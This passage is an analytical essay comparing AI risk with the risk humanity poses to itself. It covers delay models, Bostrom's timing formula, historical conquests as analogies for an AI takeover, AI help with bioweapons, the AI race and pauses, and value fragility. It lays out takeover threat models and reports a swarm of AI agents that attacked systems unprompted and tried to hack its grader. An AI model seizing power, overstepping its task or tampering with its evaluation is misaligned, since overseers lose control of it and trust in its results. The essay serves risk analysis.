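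With $k$ at 0.1 a year and a background risk of 0.1 per cent, people should wait 23 years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. With a background risk of 1 per cent, they should wait just under a year, until the AI risk has fallen to about 9.1 per cent. In this example, the higher background risk shortens the best delay considerably but doesn't eliminate it.

### Whether AI would end the danger from people

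The condition assumes that a successful AI removes the background risk entirely. If it removed none, humanity would face the same danger from itself each year with or without AI, so there would be no reason to hurry, and delay would be worthwhile whenever it made the AI any safer. In general, only the part of the background risk that AI would remove gives a reason to hurry. If the risk were 1 per cent a year and AI halved it, the threshold in the ten-year example would rise from 0.5 to about 5.3 per cent, nearly the same as if the risk had been 0.5 per cent a year and AI had removed all of it.

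AI may not end all these dangers. An obedient AI could help its owners fight a war as well as avoid one. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which advanced AI speeds up economic growth and the risk of extinction rises with it. Whether an ideal planner should accept such an AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, the planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much growth the AI brings.

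The rescue argument is strongest for an AI capable enough to stop every war and every engineered disease. Such an AI would also be powerful enough to rule the world, so mistakes in building it would be more dangerous than mistakes in building a weaker one.

### Whether the delay would make AI safer

AI doesn't become safer just because time passes. Gan models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research into stronger AI, and safety research. In the model, part of the danger comes from advancing to a stronger system (a step risk), and slowing down doesn't change it. The rest comes from having a system of a given strength in the world (a state risk), and slowing down prolongs it. A pause in which all the computers serve customers would therefore leave the company with more danger and no new protection.

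A pause for safety research does much better. In the model's illustrative scenario, people have a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly losing control of AI if development runs at full speed. If a company instead spends the first year entirely on safety, its computing power quadruples before it starts its original development plan. The plan then needs only an eighth of the total rather than half, and the company can put the rest into safety research. This cuts the risk to about 2 per cent, or 8 per cent if safety research is roughly a third less productive than expected.

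Gan took the inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so these percentages are only illustrative. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and if that research were half as productive as expected, no policy in the model could keep the danger under the chosen limit within the permitted delay. Still, the model shows that a proposal to slow down is incomplete unless it specifies what the companies will do with the time.

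### Growth and safety

A more general argument for speed comes from economics. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with state risk, the case in which each level of technology carries its own yearly risk. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous level anyway, it is better to do so quickly. Ten years at 0.1 per cent a year adds about 1 per cent of risk, while twenty years adds about 2. Stopping altogether would be the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk, however small, makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts long enough.

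This helps only if later technology is safer, and they offer a reason to expect that. As people get richer, an extra holiday or a bigger house matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk would then rise while societies were poor and inventive and fall once they were rich. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve and have proposed the same pattern for pollution.

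In their own example, jumping ahead by ten years when the risk is 0.1 per cent a year raises the chance of long-term survival only from about 65 per cent to 65.7 per cent. Hurrying AI would cancel that benefit if it made the transition even one percentage point more dangerous.

For risks from the transition itself, they find that speed may help or hurt. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power $\zeta$. Going twice as fast multiplies the yearly risk by $2^\zeta$ but halves the time, so the total risk changes by a factor of $2^{\zeta-1}$. Speed therefore makes no difference if $\zeta$ is 1, but doubling it doubles the total risk if $\zeta$ is 2. Good safety policy can change these results. A race to build AI seems closer to the case where $\zeta$ is 2, since testing takes time and a company in a hurry is likely to do less of it.

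*AI acceleration* stretches this work too far by using it to argue against slowing AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly consider speeding up all technology together, so that vaccines arrive sooner as well as weapons, which is different from speeding up AI while safety research lags behind. They also assume that governments respond well to risk, and say that their results are no argument against strict regulation. In the revised paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and may easily be high. That counts against stopping technology permanently, but it also implies that growth can be too fast.

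### Bostrom's case for speed

Bostrom (2026), the philosopher best known for warning about superintelligence, makes a case for building it fairly soon in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He thinks building it is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

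His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never doing so. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,$$

that is, when $x$ is below about 97 per cent. Averages can be misleading here. At a risk of 96 per cent, the average is 56 years, which beats 40, but there are 24 chances in 25 that everyone dies at once.

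Bostrom then adds time. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ the rate with it, 1 in 1,400. If the AI risk starts at $p(0)$ and shrinks at the rate $k$, the best time to launch is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{p(0)\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately, if the formula gives a negative number. With an AI risk of 10 per cent and $k$ at 0.1, the answer is to launch at once. With an AI risk of 50 per cent, it is to wait about nine and a half years.

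The earlier condition gave a recommended wait of 23 years with the same 10 per cent and the same rate of safety progress. The two models use different background risks. Bostrom uses the ordinary death rate of individuals, 2.5 per cent a year, which is about 25 times Ord's estimate of the danger that humanity poses to itself. Bostrom's formula also gives 23 years if $m_0$ is set to 0.1 per cent and $m_1$ to zero.

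His main results therefore do not depend on humanity being likely to destroy itself. They would hold even in a peaceful world, provided people still grew old. They do depend on counting only the interests of people alive today, for whom cancer and human extinction are equally fatal. The two are very different for anyone who also cares whether there are future generations, because ordinary deaths do not end humanity. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he says that he had planned to analyse existential risk as well, but set it aside for work that "might never get done".

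Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds that order of priorities reckless and fears that AI executives will use the paper he is criticising to justify racing. He also doubts that its model reflects what living people want. He thinks most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, a subject the paper never mentions.

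Bostrom's defence is that he was examining one part of ethics, not giving an overall verdict. That fairly answers the charge that he ignores future people, but not the point about consent. In his own model, the old and the sick gain from an early launch while the young and healthy gain from waiting, so whoever picks the date risks other people's lives on terms many would refuse.

### How long a pause could last

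Despite the 97 per cent figure, Bostrom recommends a pause before full deployment. He advises moving quickly until the dangerous system exists and pausing then, because he expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can test the system directly. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes. Computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends. A system strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might become the kind of tyranny Caplan feared. He sees fewer problems if the leading developer uses its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up.

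However, according to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The realistic delay may therefore be about one year rather than ten. If the AI risk starts at 10 per cent, waiting a year lowers the total risk if the AI risk falls below 9.9 per cent when the background risk is 0.1 per cent, or below 9.1 per cent when it is 1 per cent. A year of work that cut the AI risk by a tenth, to 9 per cent, would justify the wait in both cases, even if people are ten times as dangerous to themselves as Ord thinks.

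## Does the human threat make AI more dangerous?

Human destructiveness can also be a reason to fear AI more, although the case for rescue treats AI as a possible cure for it. How people have treated other animals and one another is some guide to how a more capable group treats a less capable one. A few people would also use AI to kill. And people are developing AI in a race like the one that produced 70,000 nuclear warheads.

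### The second species argument

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) sets out what it calls the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people can.) The argument is that humans control more of the world than any other animal because their intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually do this work better than people, and if they don't obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

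Ngo's full version follows much the same steps as the misaligned-agent argument. The comparison with other animals mainly supports the last step, that very capable systems would end up in control, because something similar has happened once before. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's summary, "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans", and his admission that this is "very far from airtight logic". It also quotes Bostrom's reply to the idea of simply switching off a dangerous AI. Bostrom said that chimpanzees had good reasons to switch humanity off, but humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligence would be better at that.

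One difficulty is that greater intelligence doesn't usually bring dominance. Grace and Young note that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them. Defenders can reply that the gap in intelligence has to be very large. According to *A response to the Richards et al's The Illusion of AI*, humans who were slightly or even several times more intelligent than rhinos probably couldn't have driven them towards extinction. This answers the objection, but it also means an AI only somewhat cleverer than people might not be able to take over.

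A more serious objection is that no human is powerful alone. Grace and Young suggest that people dominate because they can communicate and store what they learn, so each generation starts with the knowledge of the last. A commenter in the discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* pointed out that a person raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence over the world, despite having a human brain. People 100,000 years ago had brains much like ours but were only one fairly successful animal among many.

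The same commenter saw this as a reason for concern, because language models already absorb far more of the accumulated knowledge than any person can. This seems right, since a new AI system starts with most of what people have written down and doesn't have to build up a culture for itself. But much of human power lies in factories, armies, banks and governments, which an AI would have to take over or persuade people to use on its behalf. Small groups of people have done this many times.

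### Conquest from a small base

In 1066 William of Normandy invaded England with perhaps 7,000 men. The kingdom had roughly two million people, but by 1086 the English held only about 5 per cent of the land in most of the country. The Normans had better cavalry and built castles to hold what they took. They also kept the system of counties, courts and taxes that the English already obeyed and put their own people in charge of it, so they never had to fight the whole population.

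The Scramble for Africa happened on a much larger scale. European states controlled about a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914. They agreed on many of the borders among themselves. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns killed more than 10,000 men and lost fewer than 50.

These cases support the part of the argument for AI risk that says an agent can start with few resources and still gain control of a society much larger than itself. They give weaker support to the idea that intelligence decides the outcome. The Sudanese at Omdurman were as intelligent as the British but had worse guns. Two years earlier, Ethiopia had bought modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Threatened people can sometimes get the technology that threatens them, and people facing a hostile AI might have other AI systems to help them.

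Luck and allies also mattered a great deal. The English army that lost at Hastings had fought off a Norwegian invasion in Yorkshire less than three weeks before. When Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521, his 1,000 or so Spaniards had at least 80,000 local allies, and smallpox had already devastated the city. Some people argue that disease explains the conquest better than any Spanish advantage does. The usual reply is that the Spaniards would still have been heavily outnumbered if smallpox had cut Aztec strength by nine-tenths. But counting survivors probably exaggerates what the Spaniards achieved, because a state that loses its ruler, its commanders and a large share of its people may be unable to fight at all. Looking only at famous conquests also leaves out the small expeditions that failed, so these cases show that such takeovers are possible but not how often a small group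 with an advantage succeeds.

Conquest also falls far short of extinction. Grace and Young point out that powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. Nearly all of Africa was independent by the mid-1970s, less than a century after the Scramble for Africa began. There were terrible exceptions, such as the German campaign that killed most of the Herero people in what is now Namibia between 1904 and 1908. But colonial governments mostly wanted labour and taxes, so they needed the population alive. The inhabitants often fared worst where settlers wanted the land and had little need for the people living there, as in much of Australia.

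An AI that took over would be in the position of the tax collectors while it depended on human workers, and more like the settlers once it had enough robots. The colonial record is therefore somewhat reassuring about the early years of a takeover, but much less so about what might follow.

### Weapons in more hands

AI can be dangerous without conquering anybody if people can use it to make weapons. Grace and Young call this the "catastrophic tools" argument. Some technologies other than AI would threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and AI could bring them sooner and let more people use them. They give the example of Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before anyone discovered fission. A surge of research by machines might produce several such discoveries in quick succession. But they note that inventing a terrible weapon doesn't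 make its use highly likely, and that weapons able to cause extinction may remain out of reach even with fairly advanced AI.

Most of the evidence concerns biology. In December 2025 RAND published Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which disputes many experts' view that making such weapons depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in the lab and can't easily put into words. As a counterexample, Brent and McKelvey cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a difficult virology task and found that all three gave accurate guidance. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and that safety tests which treat tacit knowledge as a barrier underestimate the risk.

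Other evidence from 2025 supports this. An OpenAI model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took a test of practical laboratory problems by the research group SecureBio and its partners. The comparison used questions from each expert's own speciality. That May, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people trying to make such weapons.

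However, good advice does not guarantee a working weapon. In the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core series of tasks, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the trial was too small to exclude a moderate benefit. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed with anthrax, which also suggests that knowledge was not the only obstacle.

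The two kinds of evidence are easier to reconcile if an attack is a series of steps, as in the model of Sandberg and Nelson. In the earlier invented example, doubling the small groups' chance at all five steps raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.32. If AI doubled their chance at only one step, from 10 to 20 per cent, the number would be

$$1000\times 0.1^4\times 0.2=0.02.$$

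That is twice the original danger. Even an AI that made one step certain would raise the original danger only tenfold. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues show that AI can help with the steps that depend on knowing what to do. The trial suggests that in 2025 this help did not get most beginners through the steps they had to do by hand. Models have improved much since, so the trial is a poor guide to what a beginner could do with AI today. Nobody has shown that the remaining steps will stay hard.

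Grace and Young mention the broader objection that worries about what AI lets people do apply to anything that makes people more powerful. Electricity and universities help terrorists too. But AI differs in how widely it can help. A single system can assist with biology, computer attacks and propaganda, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas a nuclear weapon has only one use and takes a large industry to build. AI also helps people make vaccines and watch for outbreaks, but defenders may need months to vaccinate a population, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. On balance, the evidence supports a real but unmeasured increase in the risk of mass death. The evidence for an increased risk of extinction is much weaker, since it would be hard for even a very lethal disease to reach the last survivors.

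### Catastrophe without a hostile machine

Carlsmith's account of AI risk is about systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. But one system doesn't need to have all three properties, because a person or an organisation could do the planning and use an AI with no goals of its own for the parts that people can't do.

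Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, worked like this on a small scale. It made the centrifuges damage themselves while sending normal readings to the operators. It had no ambitions of any kind, and the people who made it had spent years deciding what it should do. A government with a far more capable system might do the same to another country's power grid, banks and armed forces all at once. (The AI-enabled coups described earlier are another version.)

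AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without anyone being malicious. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. An AI that analysed such warnings would probably be right more often than the old satellite system was, so officers might stop questioning it. If it then made one bad mistake in a crisis, a nuclear war could begin even though neither the AI nor any leader wanted one.

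The danger of people misusing AI doesn't depend on AI having goals, so critics who doubt that it ever will can't dismiss the danger on that ground. But the need for people also limits the danger. Conspirators have to recruit and talk to one another, which gives police and intelligence services a chance to catch them, and one person can direct only so many systems at once. A catastrophe that an AI planned itself could be much harder to stop.

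### Whether AI developers can hold back

The nuclear arms race is also a precedent for how AI developers might behave. Governments knew how dangerous the bombs were but built tens of thousands of them anyway, because each was afraid of falling behind. If AI developers face a similar collective action problem, they may build systems they consider unsafe. Grace and Young add that AI could intensify competition, though they accept that nobody knows how it would affect the many different contests in the world.

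In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development. The events of the following months are a fair test of whether rivals can restrain themselves.

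In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all agreed with him that same day. This counts against the bleakest view of the race, in which nobody would dare to suggest slowing down, although a company can easily agree in public without slowing down.

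Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs object to the companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down by itself. If they are right about the law, each company can legally slow down alone, which competition discourages, but the companies can't legally make the agreement that would remove that competitive pressure.

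The suit is therefore good evidence that restraint is difficult, although it is only a complaint and the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for an exemption. They might not get one, since Fortune reports that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the administration's view of the request. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors, and the suspicion is reasonable because the leading companies have the most to gain from a rule that keeps everybody in their current position. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin safety work.

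Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but denies that it is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies can profit from. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself. If Karpf is right, governments that have so far let the companies set their own pace are more to blame than human nature.

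### A six-week delay

Anthropic did then hold back on its own. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the company delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had forced the delay, and that it came to light less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. A company with new shareholders gave up time in a close race without any promise that its rivals would do the same, which shouldn't happen on a strict reading of the arms race argument.

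How much it gave up is another matter. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research into stronger AI continued during the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low. So about 6 per cent of the delay carries through:

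$$\frac{2.5\text{ days}}{42\text{ days}}\approx 6\%.$$

Both judgements can be right, since the delay may hurt Anthropic considerably in the market but hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. The delay may also do good that the estimate leaves out. One reader of the essay noted that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which matters more than the date if they make the next model safer.

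Anthropic also promised not to use each new leading model for research into stronger ones until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, as expected, since both sets come from AI Futures Project models.

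In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Even the 60-day wait, which is still only a proposal, would gain about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the details, he thought 85 would have been more accurate. The comparison is harsh but mostly fits the numbers. Anthropic's voluntary restraint was real, but about as small as one would expect from the arms race argument.

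### Talks with China

Rivalry between countries makes longer delays harder. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than that lead allows, and so would probably require a deal with China. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause first to show that it is serious, and resume only if China refuses to stop racing.

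The two governments have at least begun to talk. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) describes a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports the US Treasury Secretary's claim that both leaders want humans involved in every military decision made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement.

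This is weak evidence against the idea that rivals cannot cooperate, but neither government has agreed to build anything more slowly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so that their leaders could clear up a misunderstanding before it became a war. But the world's stock of nuclear warheads still roughly doubled over the next 23 years.

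## Do shared human interests make people safer than an AI with other goals?

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful because neither government wanted a nuclear war. Nearly everyone wants to live, everyone needs air, food and a tolerable climate, and most people care about somebody besides themselves. When people have come close to destroying themselves, as in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, it has mostly been through accident or failed coordination, and somebody has had a reason to prevent the disaster. An artificial agent might not need air, food or a tolerable climate, and might care about nobody, so it could destroy humanity deliberately.

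RAND concluded that human extinction is implausible unless someone deliberately seeks it, which strengthens this objection to comparing humanity with AI. Very few people want extinction, and those who do have had little power. An AI could seek it without hating anyone, because people were in the way of another goal.

In a passage that appeared as Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), Bostrom argues that an AI needn't have any of the motives that even an alien might share with humans. A "green scaly space alien" would have evolved, so it would probably care about things like food, air, injury and offspring. If it came from a social species, it might also be loyal to its group and resent cheats.

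### Needs, feelings and ideals

Physical needs are the interests people share most completely. No person could gain by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, but an AI might. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* raises the possibility that clean air, water and a stable climate would interfere with a machine's functioning. For example, oxygen and damp corrode metal, and computers are easier to cool in a cold climate. Shared needs give people a common reason to prevent a disaster such as the loss of all food, but they also lead people to fight over what there is, as settlers in Australia did over land.

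Moral feelings such as sympathy and guilt restrain many people even when they could get away with a crime. These feelings come from social instincts that humans evolved, whereas an AI would have something similar only if its training produced it. A reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by Econlib (2016), calls the fact that AI is "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because humanity isn't automatically nice either. That is true, but the reply also accepts that AIs have a real chance of being dangerously un-nice. Human sympathy, however, is weakest towards strangers and, as Anders argued, fails when the victims number a hundred thousand.

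People disagree most about what they would do with the future if they could shape it as they liked. These differences rarely matter in daily life. Scott Alexander compares moral systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines, several of which share a track through the city before heading for different towns. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules agree that stealing from the poor is wrong, but they would use unlimited power very differently.

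### Why small differences might matter

Yudkowsky argues that human value is "fragile". An AI that shared every human value except the dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated for ever. More generally, two agents with different goals can agree about all the familiar options and still disagree about which option is best, because very powerful agents also consider extreme options, where their preferences differ.

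Suppose that a pleasure-seeker and a scholar both want to spend the first 10 units of the world's resources on food and health. After that, one wants only pleasure and the other only knowledge. With 10 units to spend, they agree about everything. If the pleasure-seeker controls 1,000 units, the scholar gets only

$$\frac{10}{1000}=1\%$$

of the value that the same resources could have provided. This assumes that every extra unit is worth as much to the scholar as the last. If instead each tenfold increase is worth the same, starting from one unit, the scholar gets

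$$\frac{\log_{10}10}{\log_{10}1000}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

Value is therefore very fragile for someone who always wants more of one particular thing, and much less fragile for someone who is fairly content once the basics are secure.

### Carlsmith's challenge

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to machines. Yudkowsky uses endless repeated bliss and a life of perfect experiences in a simulation as examples of futures that have lost their value, but some of Carlsmith's friends would accept such futures. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have much in common with negative utilitarians, who want only to prevent suffering. Yet with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. Even classical utilitarians might disagree about which experience is best.

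Yudkowsky argues that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but that nothing similar corrects a bad goal. An AI that reflected on its goals could therefore end up with almost any goals. Carlsmith replies that much the same is true of people, since human minds also contain conflicting drives and people begin reflecting from different starting points.

Taken to its limit, this reasoning implies that people shouldn't trust anyone else with great power, or even their own future selves, since a documentary or indigestion might slightly alter their values. Carlsmith rejects this absurd conclusion and thinks its premises are open to question. He thinks many humans would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser would.

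His challenge presents the shared-interests objection with a fork:

- If slightly different ideals don't ruin the future, an AI with roughly human ideals might not ruin it either.
- If they do, human control of AI is no guarantee of a good future, because the humans in control would have slightly different ideals from everyone else.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar reasoning. It argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and that if humans can't, we are doomed anyway.

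The fork doesn't cover every possibility, because the differences among humans might be small enough to tolerate while those between humans and an AI were too large. In the example, the scholar would get a third of the possible value under the pleasure-seeker's rule, but nothing from an AI that had no use for food or health. Carlsmith says that nobody has yet defended the claim that people's ideals would come close enough together for this to work, and warns that the claim may be wishful thinking.

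### A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian

Grace and Young make the human side of the challenge a separate argument, "human non-alignment". A utilitarian, a deep ecologist (someone who values nature for its own sake) and a Christian might support the same policies today, but if any of them had unlimited power, the others might regard the resulting future as a radical loss. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, the utilitarian might replace humans with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. AI could give a person or group such power long before people find a way to settle these differences. The ruler needn't be like Stalin, and might sincerely want what is best for everybody.

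Earlier technologies such as electricity also made people more powerful, but none offered one group control over everyone's future, so the argument gives more reason to worry about AI than about them.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith separates two fears that writers on AI often treat as one: that AI systems will kill everyone, and that they will use the future for things of no value. Shared needs and moral feelings mainly protect people from being killed. Someone who breathes the same air and has ordinary sympathies is unlikely to wipe out humanity, whatever their ideals, although Carlsmith notes that a perfectly strict utilitarian would see human bodies as an inefficient use of atoms. The shared-interests objection is therefore much stronger for extinction than for other existential catastrophes.

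### Hanson on descendants

Today's ideals may not survive even if no AI ever takes over. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson writes that "our default future was never going to be aligned". Cultures have changed enormously over the past 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and he expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within about a century. If culture kept pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years would at the present rate. People might live to see their grandchildren run the world by values they found repellent. Most people who responded to Hanson feared unaligned AI far more than unaligned humans, but he says they couldn't really explain why.

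The descendants Hanson describes may be less dangerous than an AI partly because they would still need air and food, and most would have grown up with parents they cared about. One reader objected that his post gives too little attention to the difference that "all humans die" in the AI case. Hanson asks how sure anyone can be that fast-changing descendants would spare the older generations. Nobody can be certain, but large changes in values have not so far led a generation to exterminate its parents.

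Hanson's argument is stronger against the hope that human control would preserve our ideals. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith considers what follows if Hanson is right about this. Almost any creature is glad that nobody gave it different values, even one that wanted as much suffering as possible, so the fact that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later ages doesn't show that those values are better. A better test is whether the Greeks would have approved of later values after hearing the reasons for them. Aristotle defended slavery, for example, but perhaps someone could have talked him out of it. Drift is less worrying if values mostly change for good reasons. Hanson believes they mostly don't, which would give people a reason to guide the change, but no reason to worry less about AI.

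AI may already be contributing to the drift. In an experiment in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions not to promote any values or recommend an action, but the conversations still shifted people's stated priorities towards personal concerns. The shift was temporary, though it might not have time to fade in someone who asks a chatbot for advice every day.

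### Whether people would agree in the end

One reply to Carlsmith is that people would want much the same future if they had accurate information and enough time to think. Many moral disputes are partly about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect it to have different effects.

The research group Forethought considers this reply in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) and doubts that people would agree closely enough. Almost everyone wants health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose, and the agreement may end once people are rich enough to pursue their final aims. Some agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890, after a long US government campaign against polygamy, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Finally, no one has reflected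 on their values for very long, and people whose views are close now could end up far apart after much more reflection.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, people may find them strange and refuse to act on them. If there aren't, there is no obvious reason for everyone's ideals to converge. Forethought therefore thinks a very good future is more likely to come from compromise than from agreement.

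Compromise could achieve a great deal. If most people wanted a pleasant ordinary life and a minority wanted a utilitarian paradise, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. In the earlier example, if the pleasure-seeker and the scholar split the 990 spare units equally, each would get

$$10+\frac{990}{2}=505$$

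units' worth, about half of what either could have had alone. If they could create beings that were both happy and learned, they might both do much better.

Forethought considers threats the main weakness of such deals. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who cares about them. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value. Compromise also requires more than one side to have power.

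People compromise partly because they have to, but many also want others to be able to live as they choose. Carlsmith imagines a law-abiding group of humans whose great passion is making paperclips, which they stack in boxes in their garages and back gardens. Their neighbours might find this odd, but most would leave them alone, as they do stamp collectors. This tolerance is probably the best answer to Carlsmith's challenge, because it means that people with different ideals are not simply rivals for the same resources, though it offers little reassurance about an AI that isn't tolerant in this way.

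A reader of *An even deeper atheism* argued that alarm about different values must be exaggerated, because otherwise population growth would be bad for everyone already alive. Each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would rather live in a world of 800 million than one of 8 billion. The example shows that people can benefit from others who don't share their ideals, but they do so through trade and cooperation, which a much more powerful agent might not need.

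### Humans compared with other possible minds

Human ideals might still differ less than the goals a machine could have. Tom Davidson thinks AI values could vary more than human ones, but in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* he leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. He describes current models as more patient, honest and selfless than people. Developers reward them for seeming nice, whereas evolution often rewarded people for being selfish.

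However, an AI that seized power would probably have worse values than the average AI. Suppose we score how good people and AI systems are, and people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 try to seize power, the humans who try will average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. In this invented example, the typical AI is better than the typical human, but the AI systems that try to seize power are worse on average than the humans who do, because AI values vary more.

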